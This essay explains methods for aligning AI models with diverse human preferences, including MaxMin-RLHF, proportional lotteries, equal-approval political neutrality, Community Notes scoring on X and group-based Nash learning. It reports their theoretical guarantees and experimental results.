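*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant trained on one fitted score for everyone must serve a group with distinctive preferences less well than an assistant trained for that group alone. The paper's lower bound on this gap is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how far its choices differ from other people's. If two groups supply 80% and 20% of the data, the bound is four times as large for the smaller group.

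The difficulty behind what they call an impossibility result also arises without fitted scores. In the example with opposite tastes, no single lottery can give both halves what they want. Their method also trains a single assistant, so it can only change how the shortfall is shared.

To find the groups, the company first chooses how many there will be and starts with one reward model for each. It assigns every annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the assistant in small steps, each time improving the score of the group whose score is currently lowest.

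In one experiment, a language model simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted the annotators' choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

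When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than chance. An assistant trained on that model beat the original assistant in only 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while one trained with the MaxMin method beat it in 60%. The majority did no worse with the MaxMin method. After four rounds, the method had also sorted all 60 simulated annotators into the correct groups, but there were only two groups, with clearly different instructions, so real annotators would be harder to sort.

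Another problem is that maximin requires comparing score levels across groups, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model determines only differences between scores. The company therefore has to choose a convention for setting each group's zero point, and that choice can change which group seems worst off during training.

### How averaging can give a minority less than its share

The Moral Machine was an online survey in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors proposed estimating how much weight each participant gives to features such as the victims' ages, averaging these weights across participants, and having the car follow the average. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study this proposal mathematically for two groups, assuming that everyone within a group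 agrees.

We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling all the weights changes no decision. If the features of the cases are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups disagree in a share of cases proportional to the angle between their arrows. The averaged arrow lies between the two, and the minority wins a share of the disputes equal to the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

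| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority gets nearly its share when the groups almost agree, but very little when they disagree about almost everything. In that case, their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, so the minority's arrow mostly cancels part of the majority's, which shortens the average without turning it much.

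Exaggeration makes this worse. If the groups are 90° apart and the majority reports an arrow turned a further 25° away from the minority's, the average points exactly where the majority wants, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't respond, because its honest report already turns the average as far toward the minority as it can. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' reports settle. For a minority of 30%, the reports never settle if the groups are more than about 155° apart.

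Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but in this model the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone reported honestly. Following the preferences of one randomly drawn person gives the minority its exact share and gives nobody a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues note the old objection that this leaves too much to chance. The objection is strongest if one draw covers all cars, since one person's views would then decide every crash. With a new draw for every case, the minority would win close to 30% of disputes, but nobody could predict what a given car would do.

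### Proportional influence without group labels

A company that wants to draw a random person's favourite answer has to know people's favourites, and comparisons between pairs of answers don't fully reveal them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparisons do limit how large each group can be, where a group is everyone who shares a favourite answer. Those people choose their favourite in every comparison that includes it, so their share of the population can't exceed that answer's lowest win rate.

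In the example about main streets, the answer in favour of closure wins 70% of its comparisons with either of the others, so at most 70% of users have it as their favourite. The balanced answer wins 70% of its comparisons with the answer opposing closure but only 30% with the one in favour, so its limit is 30%. The opposing answer's limit is also 30%. The method then chooses each answer with probability proportional to its limit, which gives 54% for the answer in favour and 23% for each of the others. Each side therefore gets 77% of its proper share. The remaining probability goes to the balanced answer, which is nobody's favourite, because the comparisons are also consistent with 30% of users liking it best.

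No method can avoid this kind of loss. Suppose there are M answers and every comparison between two of them splits evenly. Any method must give some answer a probability of at most 1/M. Half of the people may rank that answer first, since the comparisons still split evenly if the other half have exactly the reverse ranking. The first half's share is a probability of 1/2, so they may get only 2/M of their share, which is a tenth when there are 20 answers.

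Kim and colleagues prove that their method has four properties:

- An answer never becomes less likely because someone moves it up in their ranking.
- An answer has no chance if everyone prefers some other answer to it.
- Every group gets at least a certain fraction of its share. The company can calculate a lower bound on this fraction from the comparisons.
- A group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting.

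The last limit is loose, since it would let a group of 30% reach 65%, but standard reward fitting and Nash learning have no such limit.

Proportional influence also conflicts with majority rule, which can leave 49% of users with nothing. The company can adjust a setting in the method to balance the two. The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, measuring how often a recommendation beat a randomly chosen film and how much of its proportional share the least represented group received.

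| Method | Wins against a random film | Lowest fraction of a group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward fitting | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Fully proportional setting | 60% | 0.49 |

Proportionality therefore reduces performance substantially in this test. The reduction was smaller when the researchers trained a small language model on questions with simulated annotators who preferred different writing styles. The proportional setting had a win rate of 84%, compared with 85% for a standard method, and raised the lowest fraction from 0.38 to 0.50. But the researchers had to use another language model to decide which group each answer suited, and they describe measuring proportionality in language models as an open problem.

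The definition counts only people's favourite answers. In the street example, exact proportionality gives opponents their least favourite answer 70% of the time, although they would much prefer the balanced one.

### Approval from both sides

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for controversial questions, "maximum equal approval", that favours such compromises. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An assistant trained instead to have no effect on people's opinions would have to hide good arguments or even lie to keep users from changing their minds.

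Stray and colleagues later tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 contested issues. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated, and had AI models answer each one in eight ways. Some answers argued for one side, some were the models' default answers, and one gave a short paragraph to each side. Participants stated their position and rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers converted participants' agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1.

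| Answer | Score from the more conservative side | Score from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to the standard on 60% of issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 0.1 lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side, but some drops were much larger, such as 0.26 among conservatives on abortion. Because the balanced answers gave each side one paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

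The results also depend on whether participants are asked if an answer is fair or if they approve of it. When they were asked about fairness, the balanced answer lowered their ratings by at most 0.02 on average. A company could therefore make its assistant look more neutral by asking about fairness instead of approval.

Equal approval gives a side with 10% of users as much say as a side with 90%. This suits the aim of keeping both sides' trust, but it gives a small group with extreme views a lot of influence if the company counts it as a side. As an alternative, Stray and colleagues mention approval in proportion to each side's size.

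### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, already uses cross-group approval on a large scale in its Community Notes programme. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. There are about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, so nearly all possible ratings are missing.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the scoring. The system predicts each rating as

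μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>,

where μ is a general average, i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency, f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's position on a single scale of viewpoints and f<sub>n</sub> is the note's position on the same scale. If people on one side like a note and people on the other dislike it, the product f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub> accounts for the pattern. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is high only if people like the note more than their viewpoints would predict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) interprets it as helpfulness in the eyes of diverse raters. X publishes a note if i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40, f<sub>n</sub> lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions.

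To guard against noise and coordinated voting, the fitting method pulls i<sub>n</sub> towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. After the effects of leniency and viewpoint are subtracted, a note's ratings must average 0.76 to reach the threshold if there are ten of them, but only 0.44 if there are a hundred. A mildly favourable rating can lower i<sub>n</sub>, because it adds to the count without adding enough to the total.

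As a result, many notes fail for lack of ratings. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the people who will see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte reconstructed the scoring for about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the other main conditions. A third would qualify with enough further ratings like those they already had. Many never get those ratings, since 44% of the older notes in this group received none from qualified raters after the first day.

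Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published, on eight measures that include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of nine months of data, this rule published 75% of the notes that X had published, typically about an hour earlier, and added about 36,000 others. The rule has some provable properties, such as never counting an additional favourable rating against a note. Nobody has formally characterised the guarantees of X's kind of scoring, whereas the core and EJR define exactly which groups have a claim and to what.

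Another limitation is that X places viewpoints on a single scale. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one dimension to avoid fitting noise. But Stray and colleagues found that Americans' positions on labour unions and the death penalty hardly follow the liberal–conservative divide, so they define the sides separately for each issue. If the members of a religious minority were spread evenly across X's scale, a note that all of them found insulting could still win strong support on both sides.

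### Comparing each group with its own best

The remaining criterion lets a company use what it knows about its users. In Brodkey and colleagues' model, the company lists its groups in advance and can see which ones each user belongs to, for example from the user's settings. Each user makes one comparison. The aim is that no group would do much better if all its members got the best fixed lottery for that group.

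If the groups don't overlap, the company can run Nash learning separately for each. But a 50-year-old woman may belong to the groups for everyone, for women and for people over 45, and she can get only one lottery. If the company treated every combination of groups as its own group, six groups would produce up to 64 learning problems and 20 groups up to about a million, most with hardly any data.

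Their algorithm instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group, and processes users one at a time:

1. It averages the lotteries of the user's groups according to their weights. If the woman's three groups have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and their lotteries give a certain answer with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, she gets it with probability 35%.
2. It draws one answer from this average and another at random from the rest, and asks the user to choose.
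3. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards the answer that won.
4. A group's weight rises if its own lottery favoured the winner more than the average did, and falls in the opposite case.

After the last comparison, the algorithm gives a new user the average of the lotteries it would have given that user in each round.

If one group's lottery kept beating the average among its members, its weight would grow exponentially. This can't continue for long, because when some weights rise in step 4, others fall by the same total. Each group's lottery also keeps moving towards whatever wins among its members, so no fixed lottery can beat it for long. Together, these facts imply that no fixed lottery beats the served answers by much in any group.

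With unlimited data, the upper bound on Nash learning's distortion (2.53 at β = 5) then applies to each group separately. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound if group membership is unrelated to people's tastes. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the assistant to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

To test the algorithm, they used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on nine tenths of the people and measured utility on the rest, repeating this many times. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home.

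| Method | Average distortion of the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 |
| A random coffee for everyone | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Knowing the groups improves on Nash learning, but choosing a coffee at random achieves four fifths of the same improvement. This is because methods that learn one lottery for everyone move towards coffees that some groups dislike. Random choice works less well when some options are plainly bad. A second test used six answers to a science question, two of which were wrong, and random choice had a distortion of 1.74, against 1.07 for the group-based algorithm. The ratings in that test came from an AI model playing different personas.

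Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that uses groups. They also didn't compare the method with others that use groups. The main tests assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, a case where the theorem gives no guarantee. With some randomness in people's choices (β = 4), the results were similar, at 1.09 against 1.27.

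### Who defines the groups, and how small they can be

The methods define groups differently. The MaxMin method infers groups from people's choices but requires the number of groups as an input. Kim and colleagues group people by their favourite answer, Stray and colleagues by their position on one survey question, and X by their position on a scale it infers from ratings. Brodkey and colleagues let the company list the groups, so people whose distinctive needs the company overlooks are covered only as part of larger groups.

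A guarantee for a large group may not protect smaller groups within it, since it concerns only the large group's average. Even guarantees for several groups may not protect the population as a whole. Suppose three equally large sets of users all want the same answer. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. If only the second set gets the answer, each group has half of what it could have, but the population has only a third, because the second set counts towards both groups' averages. Adding the whole population to the list of groups fixes this case.

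Another approach does not use groups. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe training a collection of reward models so that, for every pair of answers, the share of models that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The company can then draw a model at random or show users several answers. This preserves the size of each disagreement without requiring anyone's identity. But populations with different combinations of views can split the same way on every pair, so the collection may include combinations that nobody holds.

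In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, listing more groups requires little extra data, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups are the main difficulty, because the error for a group shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from its members. With four answers, six groups and the experiment's limit on drift, their formula requires about 200,000 comparisons from a group's members to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no fixed lottery beats the served answers by more than 55% to 45%. For a group that makes up 1% of users, that means about 20 million users in total. Going from six groups to a thousand only doubles these numbers.

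The coffee results suggest that the formula is cautious. But for the 483 coffee drinkers aged 45 or over, its margin of error is larger than the largest possible difference, so it gives them no guarantee. A company can merge small groups, but this hides the differences that justified listing them separately. It can also recruit more people from a small group, provided it gives their answers less weight when estimating what the whole population wants.
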